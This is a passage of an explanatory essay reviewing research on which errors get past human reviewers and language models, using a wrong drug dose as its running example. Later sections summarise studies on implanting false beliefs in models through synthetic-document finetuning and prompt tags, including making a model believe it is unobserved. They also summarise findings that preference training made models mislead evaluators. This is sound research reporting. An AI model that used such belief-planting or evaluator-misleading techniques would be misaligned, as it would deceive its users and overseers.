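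That second finding would matter a great deal for a pipeline. If a glaring mistake warns the reader about the rest of a document, an early check that removes only glaring mistakes also removes the warning, and the reader becomes less likely to catch the near misses. But the evidence for it is now weak. O'Donnell and Chan repeated the experiment and found neither the resistance to blatant errors nor the protective effect (discussed in Loftus, 2025, *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*). Their results suggest that even blatant misinformation can get into people's memories.

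Does a correction last as long when the falsehood is plausible as when it is implausible? Ford and Nadarevic (2025), in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity*, showed 328 people little-known claims about countries, most followed by the word "true" or "false". Some claims were plausible but false ("Dubai is the city with the most skyscrapers"), and others were implausible but true ("In France, you can marry a dead person"). After a few minutes of arithmetic, participants said which claims they had seen and how each had been labelled.

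Participants identified plausible claims correctly more often when the claims had been labelled "true" than when they had been labelled "false". This difference appeared only in an exploratory analysis of all the claims shown. In Ford and Nadarevic's preregistered analysis, which counted only claims that participants recognised, the corresponding effect of plausibility was not significant.

The study's statistical model is more useful because it separates what people remembered from what they guessed. Memory for the labels did not favour plausible falsehoods. When people recognised a plausible claim, they remembered a "false" label 76 percent of the time and a "true" label 73 percent of the time, perhaps because it is surprising to be told that a believable claim is false. For implausible claims, they remembered the "true" label better, by 77 to 62 percent.

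Plausibility affected people's guesses after they had forgotten a claim's label. When people recognised a claim and guessed that it had carried a label they had forgotten, they guessed "true" 54 percent of the time if the claim was plausible and 29 percent if it was not. Multiplying the model's estimates together suggests that people would call a plausible falsehood "true" about 10 percent of the time after seeing it marked "false", and an implausible one about 7 percent. The whole difference between these two rates comes from claims that people had forgotten and only guessed they had seen.

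The gap of three percentage points is small, but it appeared within minutes. Over weeks, as people forget more of the labels, they should guess more and the gap should widen, though Ford and Nadarevic did not test that. Their "implausible" claims were also not very implausible, averaging 4.1 out of 10 for plausibility against 7.1 for the plausible ones.

### Repetition helps absurd claims too

People are more likely to believe a statement they have come across before. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and the usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to take in, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. Knowing the correct answer doesn't prevent the effect. In a 2015 study by Lisa Fazio and colleagues, people who knew that the one-eyed giant of Greek myth is the Cyclops still rated "The Minotaur is the legendary one-eyed giant in Greek mythology" as more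 true after reading it twice.

For a long time, researchers thought that repeating a claim made it more believable only if people were unsure about it. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues seemed to confirm this in 2018, when they found that repeating "The earth is a perfect square" did not make people more likely to believe it. If they were right, each repetition would make near misses more believable but have no effect on gross errors.

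Fazio, Rand and Pennycook (2019), in *Repetition Increases Perceived Truth Equally for Plausible and Implausible Statements*, argue that this pattern could come from the way the experiments measure belief. Their explanation assumes that each person judges how likely a statement is and answers "true" if that likelihood exceeds some threshold. These judgments vary from person to person around an average for each statement. If repetition raises the perceived likelihood of every statement by the same amount, a statement near the threshold will cross it for many people. An absurd statement will rise just as much but stay below the threshold for nearly everyone, so the answers will hardly change.

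The table shows this calculation for three statements, using values like those in their simulations. The spread between people is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 and repetition adds 0.2.

| Average plausibility before repetition | Called true when new | Called true when repeated | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (uncertain) | 50% | 65.5% | 15.5 points |
| −0.5 (implausible) | 2.3% | 5.5% | 3.2 points |
| −1 (absurd) | 0.13% | 0.47% | 0.33 points |

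An experimenter with a few hundred participants would see a large effect in the first row and none in the last, although the push was identical. The effect is also hidden at the top of the scale, because nearly everyone there already says "true". The visible effect plotted against plausibility therefore forms a hump that peaks at the midpoint. If repetition did more for plausible statements, the peak would shift toward the plausible end.

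To find the peak, they gave 503 people 80 statements, ranging from the absurd to the obvious. Participants had rated how interesting half of the statements were a few minutes earlier. They called 52 percent of the repeated statements true and 48 percent of the new ones. The effect of repetition was largest for statements that 53 percent of people believed, which was statistically indistinguishable from 50 percent. This is consistent with repetition giving every statement an equal push toward belief, but doesn't prove it, partly because the analysis averages over people, and a claim that is absurd to most of them may be reasonable to a few.

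Repetition adds far more believers to a doubtful claim than to an absurd one, but it increases the absurd claim's believers by a larger proportion. In the table, the uncertain statement has about 370 believers for every believer in the absurd one before repetition, and about 140 after. Repetition by itself would therefore slightly offset the advantage that checking gives to near misses, but only for gross errors that are still in circulation.

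### How claims spread through a population

How far a claim travels on social media depends on who shares it as well as who believes it. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated how links shared in early 2021 affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. In experiments with 18,725 people, they measured how seeing particular items changed participants' intentions to get vaccinated. They used these results and ratings by members of the public to train a model that predicted the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

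Misinformation that fact-checkers had flagged did more damage per view than unflagged vaccine content, but few people saw it. Unflagged content that encouraged doubt about vaccines lowered intentions to vaccinate by an estimated 2.3 percentage points per Facebook user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged misinformation, making its total effect 46 times as large. One of the most viewed stories was a *Chicago Tribune* report that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. Around 55 million people saw it, more than six times the views of all the flagged items combined.

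This resembles the argument about near misses, in that a checker removes or holds back the blatant falsehoods and most of the harm comes from milder material that it has no reason to stop. But much of the unflagged content was not false. The doctor had died, and the report did not claim that the vaccine killed him. It misled through what readers inferred, so a checker who compared every sentence with the facts would have passed it. Other factors also affected the size of the audience. A big newspaper reaches more people than an obscure website whatever it prints, and Facebook reduced the circulation of posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The factor of 46 therefore measures the effect of exposure, and closeness to the truth is only one possible reason for it.

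The best-known study of false news on social media seems to suggest the opposite. *The Spread of True and False News Online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets on Twitter from 2006 to 2017, about stories that fact-checking organisations had judged true, false or mixed. False stories were 70 percent more likely to be retweeted than true ones, and true stories took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Automated accounts did not explain the difference, since they spread both kinds about equally.

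Vosoughi and colleagues suggest that false stories spread further partly because they are more novel. They compared each story with the tweets its sharers had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and found that the false stories were less like what people had already seen. Replies to false stories also expressed more surprise and disgust. People like to pass on news, and someone inventing a story can make it more surprising than the truth usually is.

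This preference should make many near misses less likely to spread. People are unlikely to share a leaflet because it says 45 mg where another says 30. Twitter users choose which stories to share, often without checking them, and are more likely to choose striking ones. But a program in a hospital's pipeline copies the dose into the next document whether or not it is interesting, so only a check can stop it.

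However, Vosoughi and colleagues compared false stories with true ones and did not sort the false ones by their distance from the truth, so the Twitter data don't show that wild falsehoods spread more than modest ones. Novelty is also different from distance from the truth. For example, a false report that a minister has resigned is new to everyone who reads it, but easy to believe.

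## Which errors get past people who review AI output?

People in the Moses experiments answered trivia questions. Two later experiments tested whether people who review AI-written answers also miss small errors more often than large ones.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) asked 419 people in the United States to rate the accuracy of answers written by GPT-3.5, now an old model, on a scale from 1 to 5. For each of 54 general questions, the model wrote a correct answer, a "minor hallucination" with subtle fabrications and a "major hallucination" with noticeable ones. In one example, the correct answer was "white", the minor hallucination was "pale violet hue" and the major one was "a brilliant shade of neon green". Each participant saw 18 answers, six of each type.

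Only a rating of 1 or 2 counted as catching an error, so "unsure" counted as a miss. Participants missed 71 percent of the minor errors and 47 percent of the major ones, and rated 72 percent of the true answers as accurate. At those rates, each independent check would raise the ratio of minor to major errors remaining by about half. In the Moses experiment, the ratio of close to weaker impostors would rise by about a third.

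This supports the claim that near misses pass a single check more often, but the comparison has two problems. The researchers designed the minor errors so that readers would not spot them instantly, which comes close to defining a near miss as an error that gets past readers. They did not measure how far each error was from the truth. The major versions also differed in tone. The neon-green answer called the colour a "closely guarded secret of space agencies worldwide", which a reader could find suspicious without knowing anything about the colour.

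Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. They liked 52 percent of the answers with minor errors and 34 percent of those with major ones. They shared 12.3 percent of the answers with minor errors and 11.4 percent of those with major ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. So people believed the minor errors more but were hardly more likely to pass them on.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, repeated the comparison with 560 people and answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the questions and answers, another also saw three Google results for each question, and a third did their own searching. About nine in ten of the search results contained a correct answer. The table shows the average accuracy ratings, where 5 means completely accurate.

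| | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Three results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Searching more than doubled the gap between people's ratings of correct answers and minor errors, from 0.32 to 0.74 points. But even with evidence, their average rating for minor errors was still above 3, the midpoint of the scale. They were also less confident when rating minor errors than major ones, so they seem to have found the minor errors confusing rather than simply convincing.

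### Clinicians and AI drafts

Doctors now edit and sign notes that AI systems draft. Counting the mistakes in real notes is a poor way to find out which ones doctors miss, because the person counting can miss the same ones. *LLM-assisted medical documentation*, a study of eye-clinic notes, acknowledges that it mainly captured obvious discrepancies. It warns of subtler errors, such as suggesting a six-month follow-up for a glaucoma patient whose record calls for three months.

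Planting known errors avoids this problem. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues, who put omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right into 200 radiology reports. Senior radiologists missed 10.7 percent of the errors, and less senior radiologists and trainees missed 20 percent. A reader can spot a spelling mistake from the text alone, but "left" in place of "right" reads normally, and a radiologist may need the scan to catch it. The totals combine these different kinds of error, so they don't show whether small errors survived more often than large ones.

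Human review can work very well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. That result doesn't separate errors by size.

According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to spot because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. They are also hard to place on a scale from near miss to gross error. A note that leaves out an allergy may read well and differ from the correct note by only one line, but that line could matter more than anything else in the note. *CARE* (2026) tested software that flags possible omissions in AI summaries. Three clinicians compared summaries with their sources and marked important sentences that were missing. With the software's help, all three covered more of the true omissions and also marked more of them on their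 own. But all three clinicians co-authored *CARE*, which describes its evidence as preliminary.

Some errors occur because an AI system adds details that a note would be expected to contain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, programs that write up a consultation from a recording. Two of them included a physical examination in their notes of telephone calls. A doctor who remembers that the consultation was by phone will see at once that this is impossible, but the next doctor to read the note may not notice anything wrong.

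In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), 27 people each judged 120 items while researchers recorded their brain activity. They correctly recognised 91 percent of false relations between things, 89 percent of wrong entities and 86 percent of wrong attributes, but the differences were not significant. These results don't show whether near misses are harder to catch than gross errors, because each category could include both.

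### Explanations that help and explanations that persuade

An AI answer often comes with an explanation, which may expose a mistake or make it more convincing. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) use *error verifiability* to mean how well an explanation helps a reader judge whether the answer is correct.

To measure it, they obtain two verdicts on each answer, one from a rater who sees only the question and the answer, and one from a rater who also sees the explanation. They sort the answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was right. In each group, they calculate how often the second verdict was correct. The score is the plain average of the four results:

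*v* = ¼ × (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄).

Here *v*₁ covers wrong answers that the first rater accepted, *v*₂ wrong answers they rejected, *v*₃ right answers they rejected and *v*₄ right answers they accepted.

Weighting the groups equally stops a rater from scoring well by trusting a model that is usually right. A rater who approves everything scores 0, 0, 1 and 1 in the four groups, for an average of 0.5, the same as guessing.

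Zhu and colleagues used three small models as raters and tested the explanations of seven models on five sets of maths and factual questions. The table compares two of the seven on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The middle rows show how often raters were right after seeing the explanation.

| | OLMo2-7B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 75.4% | 95.9% |
| Wrong answers first accepted (*v*₁) | 46.9% | 7.3% |
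| Wrong answers first rejected (*v*₂) | 72.3% | 26.3% |
| Right answers first rejected (*v*₃) | 88.6% | 95.0% |
| Right answers first accepted (*v*₄) | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Balanced score | 0.760 | 0.569 |

DeepSeek-V3 made far fewer mistakes, but raters who saw its explanations caught far fewer of them. Similarly, on all five question sets, more accurate models generally had lower balanced scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to reject. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90 percent right on a set of competition maths problems and had the highest score of all, 0.833.

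More persuasive explanations are only one possible reason for this pattern. A strong model gets only the harder questions wrong, and small raters may struggle with those regardless of the explanation. The most accurate models also left few wrong answers to judge, yet those answers determine half of the score. Raters could reason step by step when they saw the answer alone but had to reply immediately when they saw the explanation, which may be why they accepted some of the errors in the second case.

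Zhu and colleagues chose this arrangement because it came closest to how people behaved in a small study. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a screening test each judged 16 answers to competition maths problems, half with an explanation and half without. They had up to four minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper. They were right 83.6 percent of the time without explanations and 80.9 percent with them, a difference of about four verdicts out of 152. That difference is too small to show that explanations make people less accurate, and it gives no sign that they help. The accuracy figures also combine verdicts on right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many wrong answers the students accepted.

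When Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations of the school maths problems in a more formal, more structured or simpler style, scores fell for all three models they tried. Adding information helped. On the maths problems, scores rose by 0.02 to 0.08 when a model pointed out where the explanation disagreed with other attempts at the same problem. On factual questions, they rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and added notes.

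None of these tests varied the size of the error. A total off by one would count as the same kind of mistake as a total off by a thousand, so the study can't show whether near misses get past reviewers more often than large errors. It does suggest how a very wrong answer could get past a reviewer who follows a neat explanation without redoing the sum.

### Training on approval

Some developers have worried that models learn to write such explanations because people reward them. In 2024, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reported that training a model on human approval raised evaluators' error rate from 42.9 to 58.5 percent on questions about a text and from 31.3 to 45.7 percent on computer programs. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues later found that flaws in the set-up of the text questions make the result for those questions hard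 to interpret.

Zhu and colleagues provide newer evidence, though their raters were models. They tested two small models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, on four sets of questions at several stages of training. One stage, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. During that stage, explanations became more likely to persuade raters to accept wrong answers they had initially rejected, in all eight comparisons. Wrong answers that raters had initially accepted also became harder to catch in six of the eight.

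The paper concludes that training improves accuracy without consistently improving verifiability, though its tables are somewhat more favourable. In all eight comparisons between the base model (trained only to predict text) and the finished one, the balanced score rose by 0.05 to 0.13, mostly because raters got better at recognising right answers.

Errors can also become harder to catch without more of them getting through. On the school maths problems, preference training cut Tulu's wrong answers from 34 to 18 percent. Raters caught a smaller share of the remaining errors, but the number they missed would still have fallen by about a quarter if the mix of easy and hard ones stayed the same. The missed errors would have been more convincing on average, though not necessarily closer to the truth.

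### Knowledge, time and trust

A reviewer may miss an error through ignorance, haste or undue trust in the system, and these causes do not all favour near misses.

Near-miss errors can get past reviewers who have limited knowledge of a subject. Reviewers can reject a dose of "300 mg" with only a rough idea of normal doses, but they need to know the exact limit to reject "45 mg". The difference in how often they catch the two errors should be largest among people who know something about the subject but not the details, since someone who knows nothing may accept both figures and an expert may reject both. A 2025 experiment by Nahar and colleagues is consistent with this. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking rated major errors as less accurate than other people did, but they were no better with minor ones. Effort apparently helped only when people knew enough, or could find out enough,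 to recognize the error.

Time pressure could help near misses get through if reviewers skim the text and look up only what seems odd. But it doesn't explain the whole gap, because unlimited time in the Moses experiment helped people about as much with weaker impostors as with close ones. Those participants couldn't look anything up, though, and extra time may help a reviewer more when the label is to hand.

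A person who accepts whatever an AI system says will accept 300 mg as readily as 45, so undue trust in its simplest form predicts no difference between obvious errors and near misses. Psychologists call such trust *automation bias*, and it can be strong even in experts. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. These figures pool all the wrong suggestions, so they don't show whether a slightly wrong category misled people more than a badly wrong one.

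In the 2024 experiment, Nahar and colleagues showed half of the participants a warning that the answers might be inaccurate. The warning helped participants catch both minor and major errors but did not close the gap between the two. The catch rate for minor errors was 32 percent with the warning and 25 percent without it, and for major errors it was 57 percent with the warning and 48 percent without it. If undue trust were the main reason that people miss near misses, the warning should have helped most with minor errors.

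Reviewers can still trust near misses more than obvious falsehoods if they judge output by how it looks. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. More than half of those who had noticed hallucinations said they recognised them by poor content. A near miss in a well-written answer lacks that clue, and the survey could not count errors that respondents never noticed. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that people defer more to an AI system as its output becomes harder to verify. Near misses would then be more likely to get past reviewers if they took more work to disprove, as a subtle flaw in a long argument might. Checking a wrong dose, however, takes the same effort whether the draft says 45 mg or 300 mg, because the reviewer looks up the same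 limit.

In a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne that Ryser and colleagues cite, 66 percent of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

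## Do models take in slightly wrong claims more readily than wildly wrong ones?

If nobody reviews an AI system's answer, the next model that reads it may be the last chance to stop an error. Many chatbots use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a search program finds a document and a model answers the question from it. The model's training has often covered the subject too. If the document is wrong, the model could give the answer it learned in training instead, but only if something about the document's claim seems wrong.

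In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested how often six models, all now old, adopted wrong claims from a document. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, years, places and people's names. Each model first answered a question from memory. The researchers then gave it a document containing the answer, often altered to be wrong, and asked again.

The researchers multiplied the correct numbers for doses, news and sports records by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. They also made three altered versions of names and places. For example, Bob Green became Rob Greene, another realistic name, in the slight change, the fictitious Bilgorn Grevalle in the significant change, and Blob Lawnface in the comical one.

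The models repeated an altered answer less often the further it was from the original, but they still repeated many errors. The first three columns of figures in the table cover cases where the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, with all sizes of error pooled. The last column covers cases where only the document was right.

| Model | Kept its own right answer | Followed the wrong document | Gave another answer | Followed the document when only it was right |
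|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus followed wrong documents about half as often as GPT-4o but followed right ones just as often, so it was better at telling the two apart rather than less likely to follow documents in general. Models that scored higher on the whole test also showed a faster drop in how often they followed the document as the error grew. A better model may therefore let through fewer errors of every size, while near misses make up a larger share of those that remain.

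### 45 mg accepted, 300 mg refused

One question in this test closely resembles the invented hospital example. It asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The correct answer was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. The table shows its answer with each version of the document.

| Dose in the document | GPT-4o's answer |
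|---|---|
| 3 mg | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 20 mg |
| 30 mg (correct) | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 20 mg |

GPT-4o repeated the near miss and rejected the gross error, as the hypothesis predicts. But after rejecting 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg, which is also wrong, though fairly close to the truth. A plausibility check can therefore remove a gross error and leave a near miss in its place.

It is harder to explain why the model rejected 12 mg. That dose is only 8 mg from the model's own answer, while 45 mg is 25 mg away. If the model had simply accepted whatever was closest to its own answer, it would have accepted 12 mg first. 45 mg is closer to the correct answer, but the model did not have the correct answer. Wu and colleagues describe their distance measure in one place as starting from the model's own answer and in another as starting from the correct one, which are the same only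 when the model is right.

Some large errors got through, but one of them was much more believable than the answer it replaced. Asked for the Olympic record in the men's 10,000 metres in speed skating, GPT-4o answered 49.45 seconds from memory, which matched the answer key. When the document contained a time about ten times as long, a little over eight minutes, GPT-4o switched to that. The answer key must be wrong for that distance, because a skater who covered 10,000 metres in 49.45 seconds would be moving at more than 700 km/h.

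Comical names sometimes led GPT-4o to the correct answer. When a document named a tennis player as Sandy Bubbleyumya, GPT-4o answered with the correct name, Sandy Gumulya, although it had named someone else before seeing the document. It also turned "Simpsonsopolis" into the right city, Simferopol, after first guessing Kharkiv. The comical names were easy to reject, and they kept enough of the original for the model to guess it. GPT-4o repeated the slightly changed names, Sandra Gumulya and Sevastopol, which were not obviously wrong.

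### How sure the model was

Models were also less likely to switch to the document's answer when they were more confident in their own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to each piece of text as it wrote its first answer. Where the effect was strongest, a rise of 10 percentage points in confidence went with a fall of about 4.5 points in the chance of switching.

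This is what one would expect if the model checks claims for plausibility, because a model with no firm answer of its own has little to compare the document with. GPT-4o answered 58 percent of the dose questions correctly without help, but only 9 percent of the news questions. If it cannot produce the number of points a basketball player scored in a particular game, any ordinary number will pass the check.

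Wu and colleagues also used confidence to choose between the two answers. They compared the probability of the model's answer with the document to that of its answer without it, adjusted for the much higher probabilities that answers from documents tend to get, and kept the answer that scored higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent and cut the errors it copied from wrong documents by almost two thirds. But it made the model about four times as likely to keep its own wrong answer when the document was right.

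A model can follow a document without believing it. The standard prompt told the models to answer using the supplied text, so a model that repeated 45 mg was partly following instructions. When Wu and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to use its own judgement as well, it followed the document less often than when they told it to adhere strictly to the text. Adding four related documents reduced how often GPT-4o followed the wrong one, from 58 percent of the time to 38. With the same addition, Claude Opus hardly improved on wrong documents and became noticeably worse at using right ones.

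### Later tests with documents

*MillStone* (2025) summarises a similar result from ConflictBank, a 2024 dataset of 533,000 claims paired with evidence. Conflicting information that seemed reasonable and was closely related to a model's existing knowledge confused the model more than explicit factual errors did. This agrees with ClashEval, although the result again concerns plausibility rather than measured distance from the truth.

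Even studies that grade their errors can use labels such as "subtle" inconsistently. *When to Trust Context* (2025) sorts altered answers into subtle, mild, moderate and blatant. Its example of a moderate alteration changes the year of a village's census from 2006 to 1966, but it then describes this as creating "a subtle conflict". Forty years is a big error, but it may not look strange to a reader who has never heard of the village.

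More recent tests show that models still adopt many false claims, though the tests don't sort those claims by how wrong they are. *FutureBench* (2026) gave o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, passages with false answers about events that happened after its training data ended. The model adopted the false answer 82.3 percent of the time, even though the prompt favoured its own knowledge over the passage. A warning that the passage might be deliberately misleading lowered the rate only to 75.2 percent. A model can't check a claim against its memory of events it never read about, so it can reject only claims that sound implausible in themselves.

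When a model only has to put data into words, it may do so almost as well when the data are false. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) asked models to write text from short factual records, some deliberately false. On a scale from 1 to 5, the main model judge scored the texts based on false records only 0.05 points lower than those based on true ones. A different judge found a gap three to four times as large, which is still small. A program that turns a prescription record into a leaflet might therefore write up 300 mg about as faithfully as 45 mg. In a pipeline made of such steps, the size of the error would make little difference.

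### False assumptions in a question

A model can also take in a false claim from the question itself. Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025), in *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, wrote 1,104 questions in German that placed a politician at a rival party's conference. The politician did something normal there in the probable versions, such as giving a speech, and something unlikely in the improbable ones, such as teaching a language course or putting on a magic show. The questions asked about something else, such as whether the audience had applauded, so the model had to notice the false assumption without being asked about it.

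GPT-4o answered as if the false assumption were true in 18.1 percent of the probable cases and 1.9 percent of the improbable ones. At those rates, one check would increase the ratio of probable to improbable falsehoods almost tenfold. In the experiments on people, each check increased the ratio of closer to more distant errors by only a third to a half. Llama-3-8B, a much weaker checker, accepted 57.5 percent of the probable assumptions and 42.6 percent of the improbable ones, so one check would increase the ratio by only about a third. Mistral-7B accepted more than 90 percent of the false assumptions, with little difference between probable and improbable ones.

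These results are strong evidence that a capable model is more likely to accept a falsehood when it is plausible. They are weaker evidence about the effect of closeness to the truth. The politician had not appeared at the conference at all, so a speech there was no closer to the truth than a magic show. It was only more plausible, because politicians often give speeches at conferences.

The Moses illusion gives a more direct test of closeness in meaning. (Some researchers call it a *semantic illusion*, but Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, use that term more broadly for any confident error that rephrasing the question can correct.) In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) gave two early chatbots questions that contained a wrong word close in meaning to the right one, a wrong word more distant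 in meaning, or no error. For example, the close version of one question called the cartoon dog Snoopy a cat, and the distant version called him a mouse. The researchers showed the models an example of a mistake and told them to say "wrong" if they noticed one.

ChatGPT flagged 13 percent of the close impostors and 17 percent of the distant ones. The difference was statistically significant, but not when Cai and colleagues left out items that earlier papers had used as examples, which ChatGPT could have read in training. Vicuna, a smaller open model, flagged about 2 percent of both kinds. Its raw rate was slightly higher for the close impostors, but the statistical analysis showed an effect in the opposite direction. Cai and colleagues concluded that Vicuna did not share the human pattern. ChatGPT's four-point gap was also much smaller than the gap in the Moses and Goliath experiment, where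 people's detection rate was at least 15 points higher for the weaker impostors.

Models soon became much better at spotting such errors in general. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used 50 newly written questions, such as which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, though the church is in Barcelona. If a model missed the error, they asked separately whether it knew the relevant fact, so that ignorance would not count as falling for the error. A late version of GPT-3 noticed 18 percent of the errors and fell for 72 percent. People noticed 26 percent, ChatGPT-3.5 74 percent and GPT-4 88 percent.

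ChatGPT's 74 percent is far above the 13 to 17 percent that Cai and colleagues found, so the result must depend heavily on the questions, the instructions or the version of the model. Instructions mattered a great deal for the GPT-3 model, which detected 54 percent of the errors after Hagendorff and colleagues instructed it to check the question for invalid assumptions. Their results show that the illusion weakened in newer models, but they did not compare close impostors with distant ones, so the results don't show whether the advantage of close errors weakened too.

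### Falsehoods learned in training

Text written by one model can end up in another model's training data. An error that gets in this way is worse than one in a document the new model is given to read, because it can become part of the knowledge the model uses to judge plausibility.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how firmly training can implant false facts in a model. They implanted 24 such facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, a method called synthetic document finetuning.

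They sorted the facts into four classes by plausibility.

| Class | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
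| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

A model can memorise and repeat a sentence without using it anywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the trained model tasks that depended only indirectly on the claim it had been taught. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They also challenged the model's beliefs. In one test, they told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns.

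The model used most of the false facts and kept defending them when challenged, but it abandoned the egregious ones more easily. A model trained on the false law of gravity applied it when solving physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. With subtler falsehoods, the model usually failed to find the error even when asked to look for one.

When Slocum and colleagues had a reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, think for longer before answering, its false beliefs barely changed. It switched between the true and false claims partway through its reasoning in at most a tenth of cases. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the false claim was egregious and towards the falsehood if the claim was more plausible.

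They also examined the models with *probes*, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether it is processing a true or a false statement. Ordinary probes classified most of the planted falsehoods as true. A stricter kind, trained partly on other planted facts, still separated the subtle and egregious falsehoods from real knowledge. It failed to do so for all the events from after the training data ended and for three of the five earlier events. So the subtle falsehoods held up in the model's behaviour, but its internal activity still differed between them and things it really knew. However, the probes may have detected some quirk of the artificial documents rather than disbelief.

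The four classes are somewhat circular, because Slocum and colleagues defined them using rules of thumb about how hard each fact would be to plant. A separate measurement avoids this problem. Before any training, they gave the model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. On most tests, this probability explained roughly 60 percent of the variation in how well the fact later took hold. The model's own ratings of the fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were much less predictive.

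Models also needed fewer different documents to believe plausible falsehoods. Belief typically began to form after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so one wrong leaflet would be unlikely to create it alone. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed but repeated a smaller set of documents, belief in the more plausible falsehoods fell little. Belief in one egregious falsehood fell from 80 to 50 percent when they used 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000. A model may therefore come to believe a plausible error that a few sources repeat many times, but an absurd error needs more varied sources.

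The most worrying result for a pipeline is that warning labels weakened models' belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others. Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. The model could recognise the documents as false when asked about them, but it learned their contents anyway. A developer who finds the 45 mg error in a set of training documents would do better to delete it than to add a note.

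### False facts in the prompt

Planting facts in a model through training takes a separate run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. Researchers could use such a model in safety tests, for example by making it believe that nobody is testing it.

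They trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its fact in the tag. They then prompted the model with facts it had never seen. A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of belief rose from 9 percent in the original model to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000.

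Plausibility mattered less here than in the earlier study. On questions about a fact's consequences, the trained model used egregious facts, subtle ones and false versions of past events almost as often as models trained on each fact separately. But using a fact readily did not guarantee that the model would maintain it when challenged. Egregious facts were among the weakest under challenge, and so were events from after the training data ended, even though those events had been the best at evading the probes of Slocum and colleagues. Sutradhar and Roger explain that the model had no prior knowledge of these events, so it attributed them to the prompt.

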